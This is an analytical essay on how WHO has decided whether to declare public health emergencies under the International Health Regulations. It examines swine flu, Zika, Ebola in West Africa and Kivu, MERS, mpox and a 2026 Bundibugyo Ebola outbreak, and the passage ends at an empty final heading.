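Swine flu was far less severe than it first seemed, but nobody had the data to show that when WHO declared the emergency on 25 April 2009. The declaration was sound because a new virus was passing between people, had reached a second country and was apparently killing young adults. That was enough to meet the definition in Article 1 of the International Health Regulations, even though the true fatality rate was unknown.

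Critics of the swine flu declaration could point to the damage to trade and travel, but some of the restrictions began before it. Several countries banned pork from North America, although pork did not transmit the virus, and some quarantined North Americans whether or not they had been exposed. One country ordered the slaughter of all its pigs. Mexico suffered most. According to the Review Committee's chronology, countries were cancelling flights to Mexico and halting trade on 24 April, the day before the declaration, so news of the outbreak was enough to prompt such measures. The declaration may have encouraged more of them, although WHO advised against them throughout.

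The vaccine purchases were the costliest mistake, and they resulted more from how governments wrote their contracts than from the emergency declaration. A government that wanted vaccine by the autumn had to order it while severity was still very uncertain, so some ordering was reasonable. But a contract triggered automatically by spread alone would have committed a government to buying the same quantity for a mild virus as for a lethal one. Governments also planned for two doses per person, and trials then showed that one was usually enough. By April 2010 rich countries were disposing of surplus vaccine while poorer ones reported that they still could not get what they needed, according to IP-Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination in WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010). Contracts that let buyers reduce their orders as evidence on severity and dosage arrived would have avoided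 much of the waste without delaying the declaration.

### Zika: declaring because the cause was unknown

Zika is a mosquito-borne virus that had seemed almost harmless. About one infected person in five develops symptoms, usually a mild fever or rash, and deaths are rare. In early 2016 WHO expected 3 to 4 million infections in the Americas within a year, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. Even that many infections would not, by themselves, have been an obvious emergency.

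Doctors in Brazil were reporting unusual numbers of babies with microcephaly, an abnormally small head that often goes with brain damage. By the time the Emergency Committee met, there were 4,180 suspected cases, but investigators had finished examining only 732 and had rejected 462 of those. There was no standard definition of microcephaly for counting cases, and some researchers suspected that part of the increase came from doctors looking harder. Several countries had also reported more cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves.

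Chan contacted the members four days before they met. Officials from Brazil, El Salvador, France and the United States presented their evidence. The most persuasive came from French Polynesia, where a review of past records had shown that neurological disorders rose during an earlier Zika outbreak. Zika and neurological disorders had now appeared together in two distant places. In an initial poll, the members agreed unanimously that the clusters, and their possible link with Zika, were a PHEIC.

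David Heymann, the committee's chair, and his colleagues explained soon afterwards that they had based their advice on what was not known about the clusters, rather than on what was known about Zika. They contrasted this with the 2014 Ebola declaration, which Chan had made because decades of research had shown how dangerous that virus was.

The reasoning fits the legal definition, though less obviously than it does for influenza. Microcephaly does not pass from person to person, and if a local pesticide had caused it, there might have been no international spread of disease. Zika was moving quickly through the Americas, so the risk to other states depended on the chance that the virus was responsible. The evidence from French Polynesia made that chance hard to dismiss, which was enough to meet the definition in Article 1.

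Waiting for proof would also have been unusually harmful. Many of the mothers who gave birth to affected babies in October 2015 had been in the first three months of pregnancy when Zika infections peaked in March. An official who waited for the births would have learned of the harm about seven months after the infections that caused it, and the women infected in the meantime would have had no warning.

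The declaration was also partly a means of getting better evidence. The committee's main recommendations were to count microcephaly consistently across countries and to investigate its cause. It also advised controlling mosquitoes and telling pregnant women how to avoid bites. These precautions would also reduce dengue and chikungunya, which the same mosquito carries, so little of the effort would have been wasted if Zika had turned out not to cause microcephaly.

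Global Policy's *WHO declared public health emergency about Zika’s effects. Here are three takeaways* gave a less favourable assessment. It noted that many of the recommended activities were already under way, and that WHO had avoided the politically difficult subject of access to contraception, which could have reduced the number of affected births. Research had also started before the declaration. Some of the strongest early studies came from French Polynesia and appeared within six weeks of the declaration, so scientists must have begun them earlier. The declaration probably helped to standardise the research and attract money to it.

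On 13 April 2016, ten weeks after the declaration, the CDC concluded that Zika causes microcephaly and other severe brain defects. WHO's review reached the same conclusion by September and also found that the virus triggers Guillain-Barré syndrome. Chan ended the emergency on 18 November. The committee still considered Zika a serious problem but thought it now needed a long-term programme. Anthony Fauci, then head of the US infectious disease institute, thought it was too early to end the emergency, with summer beginning in the southern hemisphere.

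### A wrong decision or an unnecessary one?

A declaration is wrong if a careful person with the same evidence would not have made it, and unnecessary if the event later turns out to be too mild to have needed it.

The H1N1 declaration was a false alarm in the second sense only, and even that is doubtful, because the virus killed a few hundred thousand people, most of them under 65. The declaration looks unnecessary mainly in comparison with the catastrophe governments had feared. Zika was not a false alarm, because the suspected link was real. But the decision to declare an emergency would have been just as reasonable if the studies had found no link.

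The decision to prolong the H1N1 emergency is harder to defend. In June 2010 the committee saw signs that the worst had passed in many parts of the world, but Chan kept the emergency in force until August. By then the fatality rate was reasonably well understood, so the uncertainty that had justified the declaration could not justify the delay.

### Did the backlash make later committees more cautious?

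Experts accused of exaggeration might naturally hesitate the next time, and Martin Hibberd suggested in January 2020 that WHO might be hesitating over the new coronavirus. The best circumstantial evidence for this is the experience of Didier Houssin, who chaired the COVID-19 committee. He was France's director-general of health in 2009. France ordered 94 million doses of swine flu vaccine, used about 6 million and faced a public scandal. Houssin later gave evidence to Fineberg's review.

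That does not show the experience made him favour waiting in January 2020. He gave other reasons at the time, and half of his committee disagreed with him. Committee members also change with each event, so any lasting caution would be more likely among WHO's permanent staff.

The Zika decision is evidence that WHO had not generally retreated from declaring emergencies after the criticism of 2009. Chan, as Director-General, had taken that criticism personally, and in 2016 she had a mild virus, an unproven link to microcephaly and a mostly unverified case count. If WHO had been determined never to exaggerate again, it would have waited. But by then critics had also attacked it for acting too slowly over Ebola in West Africa, and Villarreal (2016) invoked that crisis a week after the declaration in *Zika virus as a Public Health Emergency of International Concern*. The more recent criticism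 may simply have outweighed the criticism of 2009.

The backlash had a clearer effect on openness. The public had waited more than 15 months to learn who advised Chan on swine flu. The Review Committee recommended that WHO publish the names and interests of Emergency Committee members when it appoints them. The Zika committee's members published an explanation of their advice under their own names within weeks of their first meeting.

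## Why were some declarations withheld when the criteria seemed met?

Margaret Chan, whom critics had accused of overreacting to swine flu, waited more than four months in 2014 before declaring an emergency over Ebola in West Africa. Her successor, Tedros, declined three times between October 2018 and June 2019 to declare one over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Laboratories had identified the virus early in both epidemics, and doctors knew how deadly it was. A shortage of evidence therefore explains much less of these delays than of the delay over COVID-19 in January 2020. Officials and committee members worried more about the effects of a declaration.

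### West Africa, March to August 2014

Ebola spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are sick or have died of it, and it killed about half of the patients in past outbreaks. In March 2014 a French laboratory found the virus in samples from Guinea. *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees and Public Health Emergency* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020) dates WHO's official notification to 23 March. Liberia confirmed its first cases within days. On 31 March Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity treating many of the patients, warned that it had never seen Ebola spread over such a wide area. A WHO spokesman replied the next day that the outbreak was still relatively small.

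For a few weeks he seemed to be right. New cases in Guinea fell in late April, and Liberia found none for more than a month. But by mid-June WHO had counted over 500 cases in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, and MSF said the epidemic was out of control.

The Associated Press reported in 2015, based on internal WHO documents, that senior officials had discussed a declaration in early June 2014 and that one director considered it a last resort. Officials feared that it would anger the affected governments, damage their economies and interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. Medical Xpress (2019) reported that WHO had feared the economic and social effects on the affected countries. None of these reasons cast doubt on how dangerous the epidemic was.

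The Emergency Committee first met on 6 and 7 August. By then four countries had reported 1,711 cases, including 1,070 confirmed by laboratories, and 932 deaths. The confirmed cases alone were two and a half times the total in the largest earlier outbreak, in Uganda in 2000. The committee found that the epidemic met all three conditions of the IHR definition, and Chan declared the emergency on 8 August. The epidemic had met those conditions since June at the latest, and arguably since the virus crossed into Liberia in March.

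Delaying the declaration did not protect the affected countries from the isolation that officials feared. British Airways and Emirates had suspended flights to parts of the region before 8 August. According to *Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2019), a *Lancet* article by Lawrence Gostin and colleagues, 58 states restricted travel from affected areas during the epidemic.

The effect of an earlier declaration is harder to judge. The United States announced its military deployment to Liberia only in mid-September, more than five weeks after the declaration, by which time cases were rising much faster. The epidemic eventually infected about 28,600 people and killed about 11,300.

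The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, outside experts whom WHO asked to review its performance, reported in 2015 that the delay was unjustifiable. It blamed WHO for being slow to decide, reacting to events instead of anticipating them, and hesitating to challenge governments. WHO's senior leaders did not act on warnings from their own staff and from MSF. The panel also blamed WHO's member countries. Many had never built the disease surveillance that the IHR require, and many imposed travel bans that WHO had advised against, which gave other countries a reason to hide their next outbreak.

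### Three refusals over Kivu

On 1 August 2018 the Congolese government announced an Ebola outbreak in North Kivu, an eastern province where armed groups were active and many residents distrusted health workers. Unlike the responders of 2014, those in North Kivu had an effective vaccine, which they gave to patients' contacts and to the contacts of those contacts. The epidemic still became the second largest Ebola epidemic on record. The committee did not advise a declaration until its fourth meeting.

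| Meeting | Cases so far | Known spread abroad | Main reason for the advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 October 2018 | More than 200 | None | Spread beyond bordering countries unlikely |
| 12 April 2019 | More than 1,200 | None | A declaration would bring "no added benefit" |
| 14 June 2019 | 2,108 | Cases in Uganda | Formal recommendations would not improve the response |
| 17 July 2019 | 2,512 | No sustained spread | A coordinated international response was needed |

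The October reason looks weak because Article 1 of the IHR covers the risk to "other States", which include Uganda and Rwanda. Mullen and colleagues found that the committee called the regional risk high without explaining whether this met the condition. The O'Neill Institute (2018), a health law centre at Georgetown University, published a statement the same day in which Gostin argued that the high risk of spread should have led to a declaration.

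In April the committee's chair, Robert Steffen, gave two reasons for not declaring an emergency. According to CIDRAP's *WHO experts*, he said that the outbreak "has not spread internationally over many months" and that a declaration would add nothing because WHO and its partners were already doing excellent work. The committee's decision was almost unanimous, according to Healio's *WHO says Ebola outbreak still not an international health emergency* (2019). Yet in the same statement in which WHO saw "no added benefit" to a declaration, it reported a "very high risk of regional spread" and a need for substantial and immediate extra money.

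Two months later the virus reached Uganda, where two people died. In WHO's *Emergency Committee press conference* (2019), the committee's acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, acknowledged that the cases were international spread of disease, called the outbreak "an extraordinary event" and said there was a risk of further spread. But he said the committee had concluded that the outbreak did not meet all three criteria, because "the ongoing response would not be enhanced by formal temporary recommendations".

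When a reporter asked how many members had disagreed, Aavitsland replied that emergency committees do not vote. They discuss a draft until they agree on it. This process can produce a single conclusion even when members hold quite different views, as he said they did that day.

### Does the treaty contain an "added benefit" test?

The refusals were controversial enough that David Fidler, a specialist in international health law, wrote an article about the controversy, *To Declare or Not to Declare* (2019). The main legal objection to citing "no added benefit" is that Article 1 describes an event, and neither Article 1 nor Article 12 makes the Director-General's decision depend on whether a declaration would be useful.

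The committee's test could fit only one part of the definition, the condition that the event "potentially require a coordinated international response". The committee treated an existing international response as a reason to think this condition was unmet. Such a response is more naturally read as evidence that the condition was met, because WHO, United Nations agencies, aid organisations and two governments were working together on an outbreak that required it. In June the committee itself urged other countries to contribute more money and the United Nations to coordinate security for health workers.

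The IHR partly support the committee's defenders. The purpose of the IHR is to control disease while avoiding unnecessary interference with traffic and trade, and the Director-General must consider the risk of such interference before deciding. The likelihood of border closures could therefore be a reason to withhold a declaration. But Article 12 lists this risk alongside the risk to health and the risk of international spread, which both count in favour of a declaration. In Annex 2, a likely trade ban is a reason to notify WHO, so it would be odd if the same danger were a reason for WHO not to declare an emergency.

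A Director-General has real discretion in borderline cases, but much less once the committee has accepted that an event is extraordinary and threatens other states, and has asked other countries to help.

### Was the committee right about the consequences?

Members had debated the unintended consequences of a declaration. When asked about these in June, Aavitsland said there was nothing to gain from a declaration and potentially a lot to lose. Governments might close borders and airlines might stop flying, which would hurt the Congolese economy and obstruct the people fighting the disease. The danger was real because the region depends on cross-border trade. According to WHO, about 15,000 people a day crossed from the city of Goma into Rwanda.

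*Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* argues for a declaration but accepts most of these facts. Gostin and his colleagues wrote that trade or travel barriers would have "devastating impacts" and that states had ignored WHO's advice against them before. They still wanted a declaration, as "a clarion call" to political leaders and donors, and thought WHO should work with the United Nations to prevent harmful restrictions. After the June refusal, Gostin (2019) complained that other countries had lacked "any sense of urgency" and had left the work to WHO and a few aid organisations. *The Lancet*'s editorial *The politics of PHEIC* (2019) described the general reaction as mostly surprise.

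The most likely benefit of a declaration was money. WHO needed $98 million for February to July 2019 but had received $43.6 million, and it had already scaled back some preparations in neighbouring countries. When a reporter suggested that a declaration would help to close the gap, Aavitsland replied that using it for fundraising would be "a misuse of the instrument". He was right legally, since a lack of donations is not one of the three conditions for a declaration. But the same objection applies to the committee's own reasoning, which took into account the trade that a declaration might discourage.

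According to KFF's *Opinion Piece Clarifies Role Of Public Health Emergency Of International Concern Designation*, members of a WHO advisory group on infectious hazards also responded to the controversy, writing that a declaration requires states to share information critical for assessing the risk. The affected states were already reporting to WHO, so on this view a declaration would have added little.

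By June nobody doubted that the epidemic was serious, so the disagreement was mostly about the effects of declaring an emergency. Under the threshold rule, if an event is almost certainly serious, the choice depends only on whether the benefit of declaring exceeds the disruption it would cause. Another thousand confirmed cases would not have helped the committee predict how Rwanda's government or the World Bank would react to a declaration.

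The isolation feared from the declaration was mild and partly brief, and the hoped-for money came. Saudi Arabia stopped issuing visas to Congolese pilgrims, and Rwanda closed its border with Goma for several hours on 1 August. The World Bank announced up to $300 million for the response a week after the declaration. But the outbreak itself may have prompted the border closure, since Rwanda acted after doctors had found more cases in Goma. The money may also have been on its way already, since Michael Ryan had said in June that his staff were costing a new plan and would ask donors for a great deal more.

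### Why one case in Goma changed the advice

In July 2019 a man with Ebola travelled by bus from Beni, the centre of the epidemic, towards Goma, a provincial capital with an international airport. When the bus broke down, he continued to a health facility by motorcycle. Staff confirmed the diagnosis within an hour of his arrival, and responders vaccinated 75 contacts. When the committee met on 17 July, nobody else in the city had fallen ill.

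Goma is in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, so the case there did not add to the international spread that the committee had acknowledged in June. WHO still rated the global risk as low. In its statement, WHO also described the murder of two community health workers, renewed transmission in Beni and a growing share of patients who died outside treatment centres. That growing share is worrying because it suggests that responders were missing cases.

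The man in Goma was not on any list of contacts. Medical Xpress reported that the Congolese pastor who probably carried the virus to Uganda in June had also been unknown to health officials. Screening was unlikely to find many such people. By July, 75 million screenings at checkpoints had found 22 cases, fewer than 1% of the outbreak's total. These facts were a better reason for alarm than Goma's airport, but most of them were available before July.

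The committee also changed its view of money. In June it had refused to treat a declaration as a fundraising tool. In July it complained that other countries had not provided adequate money, staff or technical help despite its earlier appeals, and then found that a coordinated international response was required. WHO insisted that the declaration did not reflect on the performance of the response team, although praise for that team had been the main argument against declaring in April.

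The delay did less harm than it would have done with a faster-spreading disease. Cases rose by 404 between the June and July meetings, or about 86 a week, close to WHO's own figure of about 80. That growth was steady, whereas cases in the first wave of COVID-19 doubled in a week or less. A month's wait was therefore not obviously disastrous, but the committee had first met nine months before the declaration. WHO's *Ebola Virus Disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* dates the end of the emergency to 26 June 2020, when the total stood at 3,470 cases. Nearly three-quarters of them had occurred before the declaration.

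### How consistently have committees applied the criteria?

Kivu might have been an exception because the war zone was difficult and the committee unusually cautious. Mullen and colleagues tested this by collecting every Emergency Committee statement since the IHR took effect in 2007. They found 66 statements on nine events, starting with swine flu and ending with the first two statements on COVID-19. For each statement, they recorded which of the three conditions the committee mentioned, how it worded them, and other factors it mentioned, such as gaps in knowledge or an approaching mass gathering.

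One study of the committees' statements found little consistency. The first Zika statement did not explicitly mention any of the three conditions for a declaration, yet the committee advised one. In 2016 the yellow fever committee found a risk to other states and a need for more international support, but advised against a declaration. Committees called swine flu and Zika "extraordinary" partly because of gaps in knowledge. At the time of the study, no committee had used that word for COVID-19 or MERS, although new viruses caused both. The polio committee treated the hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, as a reason to continue its emergency. The committee on MERS, a disease found mainly in Saudi Arabia, did not mention the hajj as a factor in the risk of spread.

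Mullen and colleagues left out press conferences, where chairs often explain themselves more fully, and a committee may have discussed a condition that its statement omits. The Zika committee's members, for example, published their reasons separately. Gostin, who co-wrote the study, had also publicly opposed the Kivu refusals. But the statements are public, so anyone can check the comparison.

Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein (2025), in *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, extended the work to 101 statements on ten events, up to November 2023. One of them read and coded every statement by hand, without predefined categories, and all three then agreed on the main themes. They confirmed the earlier finding of inconsistency, but also found that committees explained themselves better after COVID-19 began. The average statement grew from 1,020 words to 2,992.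 The mpox committee of 2022 was the first to discuss each of the three conditions openly, but the statement that ended the mpox emergency contained no such discussion.

Longer statements are not necessarily better reasoned, and Hemmat and colleagues acknowledge that public documents cannot show everything that members discussed. The two studies also disagree about swine flu. Mullen's team recorded that the committee had found the event extraordinary, while Hemmat's team found no explicit mention of that in the declaration. The teams may have treated conditions that a committee only implied differently. The declaration explained the decision poorly if careful readers could interpret it so differently.

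Committees have used the expected effects of a declaration, including its "added benefit", as arguments for it as well as against it. In July 2019 Tedros said it was time for the world to "take notice and redouble our efforts", and a later COVID-19 committee advised keeping the COVID-19 emergency in force partly to "maintain global attention". Hemmat and colleagues point out that attention is not among the criteria.

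### MERS: ten meetings and no declaration

People catch Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) from camels and sometimes from one another. It has killed about a third of identified patients. WHO received the first report in September 2012 but did not convene a committee until July 2013. At the first meeting, members asked for more information and agreed to meet again eight days later. The committee met ten times, the last in September 2015, and never advised declaring an emergency.

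The outbreak arguably met the definition. The virus was new and deadly, and travellers had carried it to several countries. In 2015 it caused 186 confirmed cases and 38 deaths in South Korea. At its last meeting, the committee warned that other countries remained at significant risk and called for sectors to work together internationally. Mullen and colleagues read this as an implied finding that the third condition was met.

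But the committee had a factual reason to wait. MERS spread between people mostly in hospitals, and investigators found no sustained transmission in the wider community. *Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC) has Declared Twice in 2014* also concluded that the event did not qualify. Article 1 does not require community transmission, so the lack of it does not settle the legal question. It was relevant to how large the danger was, and the committee could check for community transmission again with each new cluster of cases.

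The virus has still not established itself in any human community, and fewer than 3,000 cases are known after more than a decade. A declaration in 2013 would probably have lasted for years, like the one for polio, over a threat that health authorities could mostly control inside hospitals. Meeting repeatedly was reasonable because the danger might have changed suddenly. This approach would have been more convincing if the committee had said in advance what finding would change its advice.

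### Which reasons can more data settle?

More outbreak data can settle a dispute about how a disease is spreading, but case counts help very little when the dispute is about what governments will do after a declaration. Settling that requires evidence from earlier declarations.

| Reason for waiting | Where it arose | What would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No sustained spread in communities | MERS | Tracing who infected whom |
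| The outbreak seems to be ending | West Africa, spring 2014 | Several more weeks of case counts |
| No spread abroad so far | Kivu, April 2019 | The first exported case |
| Governments will restrict travel and trade | West Africa and Kivu | Comparing restrictions before and after past declarations |
| The affected government may take offence | West Africa | That government's own response, and experience with others |
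| A declaration would add nothing | Kivu | Comparing money and staff before and after past declarations |

The argument that a response is already under way can belong to either group. In May 2018, a few months before the Kivu epidemic, another committee advised against a declaration over Ebola in Équateur, a western province of the same country. It described the response as "rapid and comprehensive" and saw reason to believe that the outbreak could be controlled. That forecast proved correct within ten weeks, after 54 cases. In Kivu the same forecast had failed by April 2019, when cases were reaching weekly records. The remaining argument was that a declaration would not help, and rising case numbers could not refute it.

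Committees could make these disagreements easier to judge by reporting separately whether an event meets the definition and what effects they expect a declaration to have. In June 2019 the committee mixed the two, and outsiders who heard that the outbreak did not meet the criteria could easily have concluded that the danger to other countries was small. Steffen's factual objection in April had been that the virus had not crossed a border, but the committee's advice stayed the same in June, after the virus had crossed one.

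## What happens when the Director-General acts without the committee's backing?

Tedros took his committee's advice when it split over COVID-19 in January 2020 and when it opposed declaring an emergency over the Kivu outbreak. He has since declared two emergencies without a committee's backing. Most members opposed the mpox declaration in July 2022, and no committee had met before he declared the Ebola emergency on 17 May 2026.

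### Mpox in July 2022

Mpox is a disease related to smallpox that causes fever and a painful rash. People in central and west Africa had caught it for decades, often from animals. In May 2022 doctors began finding it in dozens of other countries, almost entirely among men who have sex with men. An Emergency Committee met on 23 June, when countries had reported about 3,000 cases, and advised against a declaration, though a few members dissented. By its second meeting, on 21 July, about 75 countries had reported nearly 16,000 cases and five deaths. Cases had doubled roughly every 12 days between the meetings.

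The committee could not agree. Tedros told reporters that nine members had opposed a declaration and six had favoured one. WHO published both sets of arguments without naming the members who made them.

Those in favour thought the outbreak met all three legal conditions. They expected further waves and suspected that the official count was too low, because men who feared stigma were avoiding tests. They also cited a moral duty to use every available tool, since the community most affected outside Africa had suffered early in the HIV epidemic.

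Opponents pointed out that few patients became severely ill, that a dozen countries had most of the cases, and that numbers seemed to be levelling off in some of those countries. They also feared a declaration would stigmatise gay and bisexual men, especially where homosexuality is a crime, and would create public demand for scarce vaccine. A few more weeks of data could show whether cases were levelling off, but could not resolve the disagreement about stigma.

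On 23 July Tedros declared mpox an emergency without the committee's support, which no Director-General had done before. He went through the five matters that Article 12 tells him to consider, and treated the committee's failure to agree as only one of them. He found that the outbreak met the legal conditions, but described the scientific evidence as insufficient. WHO rated the risk as high in Europe but only moderate worldwide. He said mpox had spread rapidly through new modes of transmission "about which we understand too little". In January 2020 half of a committee had treated similar gaps in knowledge as a reason to wait.

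Later events gave some support to both groups. Mpox reached more than 110 countries, but it stayed largely within the networks where it had started. When Tedros ended the emergency in May 2023, WHO had counted about 87,000 cases and 140 deaths. The declaration can hardly explain the decline in Europe, where cases peaked at about the time he made it. The United States declared its own emergency on 4 August 2022, but many gay and bisexual men there were already reducing their number of partners, and vaccination had begun. Very little vaccine went to Africa, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo received its first doses only in September 2024.

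By then Tedros had declared a second mpox emergency, on 14 August 2024, and this time the committee's advice was unanimous. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had reported more than 15,600 cases and 537 deaths that year, and a new variant had reached four neighbouring countries. The committee's chair, the Nigerian physician Dimie Ogoina, said members feared that the known cases were only the "tip of the iceberg" and that many others went undetected because of weak surveillance and limited testing.

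### From an alert to a declaration in twelve days

On 5 May 2026 WHO received an alert about an unidentified illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in the Congolese province of Ituri. Four health workers there had died within four days. A response team investigated in depth on 13 May, according to WHO (2026).

A laboratory in Bunia, the provincial capital, had already tested for Ebola and found nothing. Its GeneXpert test, the most widely deployed local test in earlier outbreaks, detects only the species of Ebola virus behind most past epidemics. MSF Access' *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026) explains that the test cannot identify Bundibugyo virus, a rarer species seen in only two earlier outbreaks. Staff sent samples to the national laboratory in Kinshasa, where a broader test found the virus in 8 of 13 samples. *The 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease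 outbreak* (2026) dates the genetic confirmation to 14 May.

The Congolese government announced the outbreak on 15 May. The same day, Uganda confirmed the infection in a Congolese traveller who had died in its capital, Kampala. It found a second infected traveller on 16 May. Tedros declared the emergency early on Sunday 17 May.

### Uncertainty as grounds for declaring

When WHO announced the declaration, it listed only eight confirmed cases in Ituri and two in Kampala, compared with the about 25 on which Chan had acted in 2009. Ituri also had 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths across at least three health zones.

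WHO acknowledged "significant uncertainties" about how many people had caught the virus and how far it had spread. It then gave several signs that the count was too low:

- eight of the first 13 samples, from various areas, had tested positive
- the two patients in Kampala had no apparent link to each other
- people were dying in unusual clusters outside hospitals
- reports of suspected cases were rising across the province

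WHO said these signs pointed to "a potentially much larger outbreak than what is currently being detected and reported". It called the event extraordinary partly for this reason, and also because of the lack of an approved vaccine or treatment, the fighting in the area and the constant movement of people. The uncertainty also helped meet the condition that the event require a coordinated response, because countries needed to cooperate partly "to understand the extent of the outbreak".

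Eight of the 13 samples (62%) were positive, but with so few samples the 95% confidence interval runs from 32% to 86%. If the 246 suspected patients were similar to those tested, between about 80 and 210 of them had the disease. Doctors may have first sampled the patients most likely to have it, in which case the true number was lower. The Kampala cases were more worrying because the two infected travellers had no connection to each other, which suggested that the virus was already spreading along several chains of transmission where they had come from. Health workers had mapped hardly any of those chains.

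The first version of the statement also included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, hundreds of kilometres from Ituri. The patient then tested negative in a confirmatory test at the national laboratory, and WHO corrected the text the same day, with a note showing the old and new wording. Emma Thompson, a virologist at the University of Glasgow, had cited the Kinshasa case as a sign of wide spread in Science Media Centre Spain's *The WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic*. The correction did not undermine the declaration, because Kinshasa is in the same country as Ituri and the Kampala cases had already established international spread.

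### Declaring first and convening afterwards

Tedros acted under paragraph 2 of Article 12, which applies only if the affected states agree that there is an emergency. He said he had consulted both countries' health ministers, and WHO thanked the two governments in its statement for their "frankness" about the risk to others. Neither text explicitly records their consent, but the use of paragraph 2 implies it. The Director-General therefore cannot use this fast route when a government denies that it has an emergency, which may be when speed matters most.

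The Director-General still needed the committee's views before issuing temporary recommendations, so the 17 May statement listed ordinary "WHO advice" for the meantime. The committee met on 19 May and agreed that the event was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency. WHO issued the formal recommendations on 22 May with some important additions, including a warning that the GeneXpert could not detect this virus and a request that affected countries report cases daily.

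Declaring before consulting the committee probably saved about two days. A committee can meet within 48 hours, as the swine flu committee did in 2009, so the Director-General could have asked for advice first and declared on 19 May. An outbreak that doubles every 7 to 14 days grows by 10% to 22% in two days, so the gain is modest, though the procedure's drawbacks are also modest.

The main drawback is that the committee's later agreement is less convincing. By 19 May Tedros had already announced the emergency, and members who disagreed would have had to say publicly that he had raised a false alarm. Their advice would have been more independent two days earlier. But the older procedure was not very open. In *WHO Declarations of Public Health Emergencies Need to Better Use Expert Advice*, the American policy researcher Roger Pielke Jr. criticized committees' secrecy and inconsistent criteria.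 In May 2026 Tedros, who had the legal power to decide, gave his evidence for each of the three conditions, and it was clear that the decision was his and not the committee's.

### How large was the outbreak in mid-May?

Researchers at Imperial College London, working with WHO and health authorities in the region, soon estimated the true number of cases at about 400 to 800 by 16 May, and possibly more than 1,000 (*Imperial researchers estimate scale of Ebola outbreak in DRC*, 2026). The 400 to 800 range is 50 to 100 times the eight confirmed cases, but only 1.2 to 2.4 times the 336 suspected cases that the team used. WHO's count for the same date was 246.

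The team used two methods. One worked backwards from cases exported to Uganda, much as an Imperial team had done for Wuhan in 2020. The other started from deaths, which are harder to miss than mild illness. McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the size of the Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus*, gave the details when they updated the estimate to 27 May:

- By then there were 240 suspected or confirmed deaths. If Ebola caused 30% of them, it had killed 72 people.
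- In past outbreaks of this virus, about 33% of patients died, so 72 deaths imply about 218 cases.
- Patients who died did so about 11 days after their symptoms began. If the outbreak doubles every 10 days, it has roughly doubled since those patients fell ill, which gives 451 cases.

The estimate depends most on how many of the deaths are assumed to be due to Ebola. If Ebola caused all 240, the same calculation gives about 1,500 cases. For 16 May, with 88 suspected deaths, it gives about 550 cases if Ebola caused all of them and about 165 if it caused 30%. The lower estimate is below the number of suspected cases, so it would mean that some of those patients had another disease.

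The estimates based on travellers were just as uncertain. Three exported cases gave an estimate of 945 cases in Ituri for 27 May, with an interval of 196 to 2,274. At least two of the three patients had reportedly gone to Uganda for medical care, which could make the estimate too high. Kim, Mills and Donnelly (2026) found in *Cross-border travel patterns affect magnitude estimates for the Ebola Bundibugyo epidemic* that the results changed substantially when they accounted for this and for how short most cross-border trips were.

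*Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026), a review by the European Union's disease-control agency, ECDC, compared these estimates with others. The review includes an estimate by Epistorm, a group led by Northeastern University in Boston, that the outbreak in mid-May was 1.16 times its reported size, with a range of 0.4 to 2.7. The evidence therefore strongly supports WHO's claim that the confirmed cases were a small fraction of the total, but it is weaker on whether the outbreak was also much larger than the suspected count.

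By 13 June, the modelling group Epiforecasts estimated between 2,321 and 8,011 infections, or 3 to 10 times the 782 confirmed cases. This does not show that detection had worsened since May, because the mid-May ratios compare the estimates with suspected cases rather than confirmed ones.

### A real emergency, and still growing

The table gives the official figures for the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The 1 June figures come from Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026), the 1 July figures from *Signal integration challenges in African epidemic intelligence* (2026), the August figures from ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026), and the November figures from WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

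| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 May | 8 | 80 suspected |
| 1 June | 321 | 48 |
| 1 July | 1,460 | 452 |
| 22 August | 5,514 | 2,642 |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 5,678 |

The declaration was clearly not a false alarm. By 24 November there were more than 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026). Only the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016 was larger. ECDC's *Ebola disease* (2026) also records 20 cases in Uganda, nine in Kenya and one in Nigeria.

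The epidemic has slowed but not stopped. Confirmed cases doubled about every 27 days between 1 July and 22 August, and about every 81 days from then until mid-November. The CDC's *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (2026) estimated a 65% chance of more than 20,000 cases within three months if health workers isolated only 20% of patients and nothing else changed. The confirmed count stayed far below 20,000, but the model assumed unusually fast transmission and did not include the precautions people would take on their own.

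Official figures still miss many infections. In August an official of Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, said countries were finding only 30% to 40% of cases, according to Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak may be three times the official size*. He thought one reason was that the symptoms are milder than in the usual form of Ebola. The death toll also suggests an undercount. If the virus kills a third of the people it infects, as in past outbreaks, the 5,900 reported deaths imply about 18,000 infections, and any unreported deaths would raise that estimate.

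The committee has met twice more, in August and on 17 November. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports that in August the committee called the epidemic's rapid growth a matter of "grave concern". Tedros kept the emergency in force the day after the November meeting. He issued new recommendations on 25 November, according to dpa-AFX's *WHO Updates Guidelines To Control Ebola Outbreak In DR Congo* (2026), and WHO announced them on 27 November. He recommended more work where cases are rising, safer injections in clinics, and faster diagnosis and treatment. WHO still considers insecurity a major obstacle.

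### Did help come sooner?

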